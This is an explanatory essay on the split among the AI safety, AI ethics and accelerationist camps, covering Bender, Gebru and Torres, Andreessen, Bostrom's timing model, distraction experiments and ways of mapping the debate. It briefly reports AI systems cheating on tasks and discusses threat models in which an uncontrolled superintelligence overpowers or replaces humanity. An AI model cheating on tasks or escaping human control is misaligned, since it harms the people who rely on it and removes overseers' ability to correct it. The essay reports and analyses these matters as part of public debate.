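Some of their argument was about environmental harm. They cited an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The search made this an extreme case. Training BERT, a well-known language model, took about as much energy as a flight across America. They also asked whether people in the Maldives, who may lose their country to the sea, should bear the harm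 from English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

They also criticized the training data, because text from the internet overrepresents younger people and those in developed countries, and because larger datasets are harder to inspect. They recommended that developers build datasets no larger than they can properly document.

People remember the paper by Bender and colleagues for its claim that language models were "not performing natural language understanding" and succeeded only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating the form of language. Readers supply the meaning, which leads researchers and the public to take synthetic text too seriously.

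Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, to show how little it takes to produce this effect. ELIZA swapped pronouns and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" She argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping separate programs for folding proteins, playing chess and matching faces under one label creates the illusion of a single machine that can learn anything. She also says that companies infer general abilities from scores on limited tests, without a theory of how the system gets its answers. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her saying more bluntly that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

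### The capability record beside it

By 2026 AI systems could finish research tasks that can take an expert days, or hack into Hugging Face. These abilities are hard to explain as readers imagining meaning. A reader can see more meaning in a paragraph than is there, but whether a program runs or a break-in succeeds doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation.

Bender could answer that code is also text, so this is still manipulation of form. She may be right, but if a system can do days of expert research by manipulating form, it can probably do a lot of other paid work the same way. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a machine could meet that definition without understanding anything in Bender's sense. The hype claim therefore needs support other than the absence of understanding.

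Doubt about AGI does have some support. AI systems still cheat on some tasks and fail at others, and Anthropic produced its figure for AI-led research itself, the sort of claim Bender tells people to distrust. The record counts against the view that these systems only appear capable, but it doesn't show that AGI is close.

The 2021 claim that readers project meaning onto fluent text still seems sound, and it probably matters more now that so many people talk to chatbots. The concerns about skewed and undocumented data also remain valid. The energy figures are out of date, but Bender and colleagues had already noted that running a model might eventually use far more energy than training it. Whether models understand language depends partly on what "understand" means, and listing the tasks they can complete can't settle that.

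The term "stochastic parrot" has proved a poor guide to what models can't do. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was more careful about this than many who quote it. The paper expected models to keep growing for as long as size improved performance, so it wasn't forecasting a plateau. In August 2026, Alternatives Humanitaires still explained the nickname by saying that everything a chatbot does amounts to predicting an output from statistics. Even if that is how chatbots work, it sets no obvious limit on what they can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in 2022 when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender took this as an attempt to deflect a description that undermined what he was selling.

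### Doctorow and Hanna

Other current sceptics focus more on the business of AI than on the technology. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, told Salon in 2026 that AI is "the biggest tech bubble we've ever had" and exists because its "promoters are promising that they can replace labor".

Doctorow attributed the bubble to how investors price shares. Once a company saturates its market, it stops growing, and investors cut the value of its shares to a fraction of what it was. Executives paid in shares lose money, and the company can no longer use highly priced shares to buy other firms. It needs a new story about growth, and AI provides one. Doctorow put the bubble at $700 billion when he wrote his latest book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, and at $1.4 trillion a year later. He wants it to burst soon because a larger one would do more damage.

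The title comes from automation theory, where a centaur is a person assisted by a machine. A reverse centaur is a person who follows a machine's instructions, such as a poorly paid driver directed by an algorithm.

Spending that doubles in a year fits a bubble, but it also fits a product that customers want. Which one it is depends on whether the companies eventually earn the money back. Evidence about what AI can do could therefore undermine Doctorow's argument in a way that it couldn't undermine Gebru's audit, since AI that replaced a lot of labour at a profit would fulfil the promise. Investors can also lose a fortune on a technology that works.

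Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, focuses on workers. "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class," she says in the Truthout podcast episode *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026). Kelly Hayes, the host, argues that employers are drawn by the promise of eliminating workers but far more often use AI to watch, control and devalue them. The threat of replacement can hold down wages even when the software couldn't do the job, so Hanna's charge could be true whether AI turns out to be very capable or mostly hype.

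### The TESCREAL critique

The ethics camp's broadest attack on AGI is about the idea's origins. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build AGI to seven related movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The earlier movements looked forward to remaking human beings with technology or spreading into space. Much of the safety camp's membership and reasoning came from the later ones.

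According to Häggström, who disagrees, Torres thinks that if safety people and boosters share these roots, then people who want to slow AI down can't be trusted as allies. Torres expects them to join the race to superintelligence once they believe someone has solved alignment. In Torres's view, superintelligence is an inherently Western and colonial project, so making it safe would not make it acceptable. Gebru and Torres also connect the movements with eugenics and racism.

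Häggström grants that some of this fits the facts. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction and kept racing, and until about 2022 people in AI safety largely avoided talking about slowing down for fear of looking like Luddites. The later calls for prohibition are also consistent with Torres's prediction, since neither MIRI nor the signatories of the 2025 statement asked for a permanent ban.

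But Häggström describes much of the paper as "grievance archaeology" and accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting misleadingly. Hinton had said he considered the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than biased AI, but he added that such problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out that second remark, which makes Hinton sound as if he didn't care about these problems.

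More basically, the origins of a belief don't tell you whether it is true. A claim about what a training process produces needs testing, whoever first made it. Tracing origins is more useful for deciding whom to trust with power, which is probably what Torres cares about most. Häggström does some of this too. He says that ethicists who dismiss extinction risk rarely offer good arguments, then suggests psychological reasons for their view, including an attachment to identity politics, though he labels this speculation.

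### The distraction argument and its tests

Hanna and Bender gave a 2023 article in Scientific American the title *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Laid out in full, the argument behind it goes something like this:

1. The public, lawmakers and funders have a limited amount of attention and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Warnings about extinction take a large share of it.
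3. Much of that share would otherwise have gone to harms that people suffer now.
4. Those harms are real and extinction is speculative, so the shift leaves people worse off.

Some critics add that companies cause the distraction on purpose, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, endorsed a similar argument and called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive".

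The last step depends on whether the risk is real. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, who works on AI ethics, calling it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He accepts that there is a strong case for moving the money if she is right. But if the risk is real, getting people to stop talking about it would be a serious mistake. Surveys can't settle whether it is real, but researchers can test whether worrying about one harm makes people worry less about another.

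For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for ideology and gender. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

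The extinction headlines worked, in that readers rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right about the public, the same readers should also have become less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The effects on those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | June 2024 |
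|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would look true by luck. After the correction, only the first increase of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would predict. The drop of 0.42, the only result in favour of distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger June study didn't reproduce it. In that study people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

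This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias, but it is fairly narrow. Participants read five items once and answered straight away, which is unlike years of news coverage, and a person can rate both dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes beyond what the experiments can support. Hoes made a more careful claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

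Other research supports this. Häggström explains that if the total attention given to two neighbouring fields is fixed, one can gain attention only if the other loses it. But attention to one may also increase the total, and if enough of the increase goes to the other, both gain. He cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics. He also cites Grunewald, who used several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics and found a substantial increase in the rest of 2023 after that spring's open letters. GPT-4 also came out that spring, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the letters. Häggström concludes only that it is too early to be certain that coverage of AI safety hurts AI ethics.

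Extinction may not draw much public concern away from present harms anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilize people for long. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

None of these experiments studied funders. Müller and Spielkamp complain that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The MacArthur Foundation's 2025 grant to DAIR was $800,000 for 22 months. The first figure is a funder's total and the second is a single grant, so their ratio means little, but the gap helps explain why surveys of newspaper readers don't reassure the ethics camp.

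The $336 million was a distraction only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent it on present harms. It seems more likely that the foundation would have chosen another of its causes, such as pandemics. The distraction argument is more plausible for government budgets and lawmakers' time, where the two concerns compete more directly. Müller and Spielkamp note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich was later one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access, but not what Heinrich would have worked on without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare budgets, grant applications and legislative agendas before and after the warnings of 2023.

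## The boosters: why they want AI built faster

Boosters worry about the harm of building AI too slowly. They have four separate arguments for going faster. The first is that AI could save a great many lives, so delay would lead to deaths. The second is that markets steer technology better than regulators do. The third is that a rival country will build powerful AI if America doesn't. The fourth, made only by a small minority, is that it would be no great loss if machines replaced us.

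Boosters often make several of these arguments at once, though the arguments sometimes conflict. Andreessen thinks central planning is doomed to fail, while the American government's plan for beating its rivals lists more than 90 federal policy actions.

### Growth saves lives

In his manifesto, Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going, because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He believes "everything good is downstream of growth", and cites inventions that solved material problems, such as vaccines for pandemics and the Green Revolution for starvation.

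Marc Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He therefore argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He also wants intelligence and energy to increase each other until physical goods are as cheap as pencils. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do now, and then a thousand times more.

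His main example of harmful caution is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology's makers should show it is safe before anyone relies on it, for holding back civilian reactors. The example shows that blocking a technology can do harm, and that the harm is easy to miss because nobody can name the people a reactor would have saved. But a reactor accident can't kill everybody, whereas the safety camp fears that AI could.

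Meyer objected to the accusation of murder by asking about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen gives no estimate of that risk, but he in effect treats it as zero when he writes that people "will always be the masters of technology".

### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did a lot to spread the fear of AI catastrophe, makes a more careful version of the argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

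His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If there is a probability *x* that the machine immediately kills everyone, launching it gives people more years on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

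The 97% figure answers the question of whether to launch now or never. Few people in the debate want never, and even MIRI wants a ban only until somebody knows how to align a superintelligence. It is more useful to ask whether waiting another year would save lives. Here is that calculation under some deliberately simple assumptions:

- Eight billion people are alive, and 62 million of them die each year (170,000 a day).
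- If superintelligence goes well, those deaths stop at once.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies.
- A year of safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%.
- All deaths count equally, and only people alive today count.

| Probability of catastrophe now | After one year | Expected deaths caused by waiting | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Better choice |
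|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 61 million | 8 million | Launch |
| 5% | 4.5% | 59 million | 40 million | Launch |
| 10% | 9% | 56 million | 80 million | Wait |
| 50% | 45% | 34 million | 400 million | Wait |

In the 10% row, 62 million people die during the year of waiting. There is a 9% chance that AI would have killed them later anyway, so waiting loses about 56 million lives. Waiting also lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which saves an expected 80 million of the world's eight billion people. The lives lost and saved are equal when the probability of catastrophe is about 7%.

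The second assumption is very generous to the boosters, since new drugs need trials and then years to reach most patients. The assumption about safety research is a guess, and the balance point depends heavily on it. It would rise to about 28% if a year's research cut the risk by only a fiftieth, and fall to 1.5% if the research cut the risk in half.

Two people can agree about the 170,000 deaths and still disagree about delay if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%. Calling delay murder makes sense only if the risk is low or waiting does little to reduce it. But someone who starts with a risk estimate of 50% and repeats the calculation every year would wait about two decades, during which more than a billion people would die.

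Bostrom works through more complicated versions, in which people care less about distant years or get less from each extra century of life. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. In many cases he would move quickly until AGI is possible, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn the most from studying the real system. Andreessen's rule against any deceleration would forbid that pause.

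Bostrom warns at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that factors he left out would affect which timing is best overall. One reader on LessWrong replied that the paper's assumptions settle the answer in advance, because if humanity should risk almost anything to make people now alive immortal, and only AI can do that, then of course it should take the gamble. Others objected that he left out people's desire for humanity to outlast them and the possibility that AI might bring about fates worse than death.

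Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of ethics and didn't endorse it as the whole of ethics. He also thought governments care much more about living citizens than about people in the far future. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. Counting future generations would also favour waiting, since extinction would then mean losing far more than eight billion lives.

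Other dangers could be a reason to build AI faster. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered diseases, so a delay would leave them exposed for longer. He argues that delay tends to make humanity safer if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and less safe if it is low.

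The promise of wealth is a weaker reason to take risks than the promise of longer lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs faster growth against extinction. The result depends heavily on θ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and the paper finds that the planner should accept very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

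In one of its scenarios, the danger also rises with consumption, and nobody acts to reduce the danger. Humanity's expected survival time is then √(π / (2ε*g*)), where *g* is the growth rate and ε is how strongly consumption raises the danger. Growth four times as fast would halve that time. Having goods as cheap as pencils is therefore not worth much risk to people who are already comfortable, though a cure for cancer might be.

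### Markets instead of regulators

Andreessen also thinks governments are bad at deciding when AI is safe enough, for a reason he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people who know what they need and what things cost them. No central office can collect it, but prices reflect it. Customers also punish a company that serves them badly, whereas a bureaucracy can keep making the same mistake.

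This is a good argument against officials deciding which chatbots people should want, but a weaker one when AI harms people who aren't customers. Someone the police arrest because software misidentified them didn't buy the software, so they can't respond by switching to a competitor. Market discipline also works by letting companies fail and learn, which doesn't help if the first serious failure is one nobody can recover from.

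Critics also ask who would get the gains. Andreessen expects most of them to go to society, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. He also expects wages to rise, because technology makes workers more productive. He doesn't expect mass unemployment because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others, since their time is limited.

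But "society" in the 98% includes everyone from billionaires to the unemployed, and the figure doesn't show how they divide it. Comparative advantage also guarantees only that people will have something to do. If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, nobody has much reason to pay a person more for the same work. Lovely wrote in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that an obedient AGI would be "the worker capitalists dream of", with no wages and no risk of a union. Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly write that Andreessen assumes free markets will distribute the benefits fairly.

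Andreessen replies that human wants are infinite, so there will always be more jobs, and that every fall in prices is a pay rise for buyers. He rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". But if wages did collapse, cheap goods wouldn't help people with no income, and he would have ruled out an obvious remedy. Boosters have a better reply in Bostrom's argument that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from an early launch, though this is true only if the treatments reach them.

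### The race with China

The American government argues for building AI faster so that other countries don't get there first. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. More than 60 countries then signed a joint statement, but the United States did not. The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way rift in which the United States was hands-off, Europe was tightening its rules and China was expanding AI through state-backed companies.

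That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by declaring that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The stated reason, quoted in Asia Times, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. President Trump's statement in the plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025). In 2026 the White House was also pressing state legislatures not to pass AI laws, as the policy writer Anton Leicht notes in *Failing the Future*.

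Andreessen agrees that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. But people can support racing without sharing his optimism about AI. Even someone who thought AI was very dangerous might want a democracy to have it first, and some people in the safety camp came to favour racing for this reason. The argument holds only if the winner can control what it builds, because otherwise winning just means losing control before anyone else does. The administration compares its race with the space race, but a failed launch killed only the crew, while losing control of AI could harm many more people.

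A race also discourages caution, since a company that stops for three months of tests may lose its lead to one that doesn't. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. Better safety techniques might not reduce the danger if these actors respond by launching systems they would otherwise have held back.

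Boosters reply that stopping while others continue would be worse. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. It might push the work towards less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of state control. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

These are serious problems for a pause in one country, and an international agreement would have to deal with cheating. A country that is ahead could also use some of its lead to work on safety, which may be the best argument for trying to win. But it would have to decide in advance how large a lead is enough, and if its goal is unchallenged dominance, it has no obvious point at which to slow down.

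### Machine successors

All three arguments so far rest on the premise that people should be around to enjoy the results, but a few influential technologists don't seem to mind if humanity doesn't survive. Lovely opens *My Cover Story in Jacobin* with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution". Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist", meaning they unfairly favour our species.

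Lovely also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who said in 2023 that AI might replace humans altogether and that "we should not resist succession". In a 2015 talk, he asked whether it would be so bad if another form of intelligent life came after us.

The best argument for this view is probably that each generation already expects to be replaced by children who will think differently. But children don't usually kill their parents. An AI successor might also have no experiences, or want things that nobody alive today would consider worthwhile. And even if machine minds could matter as much as ours, it isn't clear why a handful of technologists should decide for everyone else whether AI should replace humanity.

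Most boosters don't hold this view. Andreessen calls his machine of markets and technology "pro-human" and says it works for us. If he is right, he has as much reason as MIRI to want machines that stay under human control.

### Accelerationists and doubters

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts, and its name plays on effective altruism. Its best-known founder posts as Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a chip start-up. In his early posts, he describes the growth of intelligence and energy use as a natural tendency of the universe that people should help along, and he professes no particular loyalty to biological life, a view close to Sutton's. Andreessen lists Beff Jezos first among his "patron saints" and defines accelerationism as deliberately driving technological development so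 that its gains keep compounding. According to Prospect, Andreessen has embraced the label "TESCREAList", which Gebru and Torres coined as a criticism.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has mostly been good for people and that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI might be an exception and that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. His defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and avoid giving any one group control. McAleese recommends something similar under the name differential technological development. This approach is harder to apply to AI itself, because a system that finds flaws in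 software helps attackers as well as defenders. In January 2025 Buterin suggested that, as a last resort, the world should be able to cut its industrial-scale computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, a proposal few boosters would accept.

Some opponents of restrictions don't expect today's methods to lead to AGI. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) describes both optimists and supporters of a pause as believing that AI will determine civilization's fate. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doesn't fit either group. He has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and that machines will need to learn how the physical world works. He opposes limits on research and on openly released models, and has said governments should regulate particular uses of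 AI instead.

LeCun therefore can't rely on the argument about delay, at least for the systems companies sell now, because that argument depends on very powerful AI being close. He thinks restrictions would guard against a danger these systems don't pose and leave the technology in the hands of a few companies. Rapid progress in language models would count against LeCun, but it would support the safety camp and Andreessen's claim that AI could soon do enormous good.

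### Whether acceleration works as politics

Leicht wants the pro-technology side to survive but thinks its current strategy will destroy it. He wrote *Failing the Future* in the spring of 2026, 15 months after Trump's second inauguration. In it, he says that with public concern about AI growing, maximal acceleration is "more luxury belief than policy platform".

By his account, the accelerationists have mainly asked governments not to interfere. They sought a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them, and an industry-funded political committee attacked candidates who supported regulation. Their allies controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, but the result was neither a moratorium nor any substantive regulation.

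Leicht argues that this stalling will fail over three periods. In the long run there will be comprehensive regulation, and people who spent years denying the need for it will have little influence on what it contains. Before then, the least careful companies will cause incidents that turn the public against all of them. He estimates that capabilities become widely available about nine months after they appear in the most advanced models, so he thinks serious misuse before the next presidential election is quite plausible. In the 2028 primaries, populists in both parties will attack AI, and moderates will have no record on AI risks that they can defend.

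He wants accelerationists to help pass a real law after the 2026 midterms, with at least an active labour policy and some third-party oversight, and to spend their money supporting moderates. He is encouraged by OpenAI's Industrial Policy Blueprint, in which the company is open to transfer payments and shorter working weeks, but he suspects that it may be only for show. He admits that committed accelerationists are unlikely to agree, so he hopes that more moderate donors will set up their own groups.

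This criticism of the boosters' tactics is a forecast, and it doesn't show that faster AI would be bad. A committed booster could reasonably reply that a stalemate suits people who want the government to do nothing, and that a few years without binding rules may be enough if AGI arrives before 2028. That reply depends on nothing going badly wrong in the meantime. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were also major causes.

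## Whether there are really three camps

People often call LeCun a booster even though he doubts that today's AI will lead to AGI. Hinton wants superintelligence prohibited for now, but he also writes papers with senior people from the companies trying to build it. If such cases are common, the three camps may be a poor description of the debate.

A camp can be a set of opinions that usually go together, so that someone's view of extinction risk lets you guess their view of regulation. It can also be a group of people who work together. The two need not match, because people can share opinions without meeting, and colleagues can disagree. Most attempts to map the debate divide it by opinion, based on what people have written. More recently, researchers have measured who collaborates with whom and what people disagree about, though apparently nobody has measured all three camps at once.

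### Rival maps

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) divides the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers are the safety camp, whose best-known members are Hinton and Bengio. The reformers, who include Buolamwini and Gebru, are the ethics camp and are unrelated to Lovely's AI reform.

The warriors are harder to match with Lovely's boosters. They talk about competition and national security, some because they are worried about China or terrorists and others because they stand to make money. Schneier and Sanders name Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. They also quote the investor Reid Hoffman, who wants to speed up technology, but they have no separate category for someone who simply thinks AI will make people better off.

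They sort people partly by vocabulary (safety, ethics, security or economics) and partly by what each group stands to gain. They also say they agree with the reformers and call the doomsayers' case a "misguided bet with our future". Lovely drew his map to argue for an alliance, so neither map is neutral.

A scheme posted on an online forum in 2023 is closer to Lovely's. Its three positions are doomer, booster and realist, which is roughly the ethics camp. It was an attempt to make sense of that year's Munk Debate, in which Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper) opposed them for different reasons. LeCun thought engineers would solve the problems as they arose. Mitchell doubted that AI would become that powerful in the near term and worried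 more about lost jobs and disinformation.

According to this scheme, two of the camps side against the third on almost every important issue. This would explain why alliances in the debate seem to change with the subject. But there are four possible pairs of answers to the questions of whether AGI is close and whether AI is very harmful. People who answer no to both probably find AI less important and so say less about it, which may be why the debate seems to have three sides. LeCun seems to be one of these people, though he does take part in the debate.

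Oldenburg and Papyshev cover all three of Lovely's camps and are more explicit about their method. They study "sociotechnical imaginaries", meaning shared visions of the future that a technology could bring about. They chose one text for each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's *Research Philosophy*. Then they asked the same questions of each text, on four dimensions:

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
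|---|---|---|---|
| The future to aim for | Survival first | Growth and abundance | Technology that serves marginalized communities |
| Who should lead | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities affected |
| Science and technology | Could slip out of human hands | The engine of progress | Political, and sometimes best refused |
| Where things are heading | Extinction, unless governments stop it | Prosperity, unless regulators get in the way | Deeper inequality, unless people resist |

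Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude from the last row that all three camps are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. That seems a weak similarity. A doctor who says you will die without an operation isn't a fatalist, and most warnings take this form.

The comparison shows that the three texts differ on much more than the size of a risk. But it can't establish how many camps there are, because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the three groups first and then found a text to represent each. A single text is also weak evidence of how far the rest of its group agrees with it. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and leave a full taxonomy to later research.

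*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts people by what they expect to happen. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody will be able to control it, and humanity will die out or permanently lose power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over many human tasks but won't overturn the existing economic and political order.

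Which of these doctrines people hold depends on how they answer two questions. Those who doubt that AI will be so transformative hold the replacement doctrine. Those who think it will be divide over whether its operators can control it. Amadori and colleagues stress that believers in dominance and extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance, and even that an uncontrolled superintelligence would defeat us. The two groups disagree about whether somebody will solve the control problem in time.

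Sorting people by doctrine groups some who would not expect to be allies. Andreessen expects people to go on working and trading, so he seems to share the replacement doctrine with critics who expect AI to put people out of work. Amadori and colleagues say that views within this doctrine range from highly optimistic to pessimistic. Some individuals also fall under more than one doctrine. Amadori and colleagues cite a paper co-written by Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as evidence for the dominance doctrine, because it compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also cite it for the extinction doctrine, because it says that losing control is the default if people let AI improve itself at full speed. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines.

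### Where to put Sam Altman

Even someone as well known as Altman ends up in different places on these maps, which suggests that they aren't all rough pictures of the same three groups. Schneier and Sanders place him themselves, and the other rows apply each map's criteria to what he and OpenAI have said and done.

| Map | What it sorts people by | Altman's place |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, boosters, ethics | Whether AGI is feasible, and whether it would be good | Safety by his warnings, booster by his work |
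| Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Language and interests | Warrior |
| Doomers, boosters, realists | Views on extinction and present harms | Between doomer and booster, since he thinks the risk is real but solvable |
| Three imaginaries | How each group assesses the risk | Nearest to MIRI, which wants governments to ban what he is building |
| Dominance, extinction, replacement | What happens after superintelligence | Extinction by the statement he signed, dominance by OpenAI's optimism about control |

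Altman is hard to place, partly because a chief executive has commercial reasons both to warn about a product and to promote it. Yudkowsky would be easy to place on every map. So the camps seem to describe the people with the most definite views fairly well, but they are much less reliable for people who think AI is very dangerous and want to build it anyway. This group includes the heads of several leading companies and probably has more influence over the technology than anyone else in the debate.

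### The objection that views are plural

Bristow and colleagues reject the whole exercise of sorting people into a few camps, though their main target is the two-way division between ethics and safety. They list issues on which people disagree, including:

- whether AI will soon do most of the economically useful tasks that people do
- whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic
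- whether people can still change the course of the technology
- whether openly released models will pose a significant risk

Their list has nine issues. If each allowed only a yes or no answer, there would be 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. They also name groups that don't fit into any three-way division, such as security professionals, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries. Political divisions cut across the camps too, since both the left and the right include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't.

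This doesn't yet show that the camps are imaginary. If most people held only a few of the 512 combinations, it would be reasonable to talk about camps, just as we talk about political parties whose members disagree on some policies. Bristow and colleagues accept that opinions on these issues may correlate with the division between ethics and safety. They think a root difference is how likely people consider AI that nobody can control.

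Bristow and colleagues also worry that the names could make the camps more real. When people with mixed opinions end up in opposing groups, political scientists call it "ideological sorting". Stereotypes then become easier to believe, and there are fewer "surprising validators", people who help each side understand the other by publicly agreeing with the other side on some point. Bristow and colleagues fear that division could weaken the response to AI, as it did with climate change and the Covid pandemic.

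If they are right, the number of camps can change. A description of the camps that was wrong in 2023 could become accurate a few years later because people learned from it which side they were on.

### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the best measurement of the camps as groups of people, but it covers only safety and ethics, not boosters. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

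The researchers called a paper pure safety if it matched keywords only from the safety list, pure ethics if only from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper.

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of collaborations that link two authors from the same field. That share was 83.1%. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

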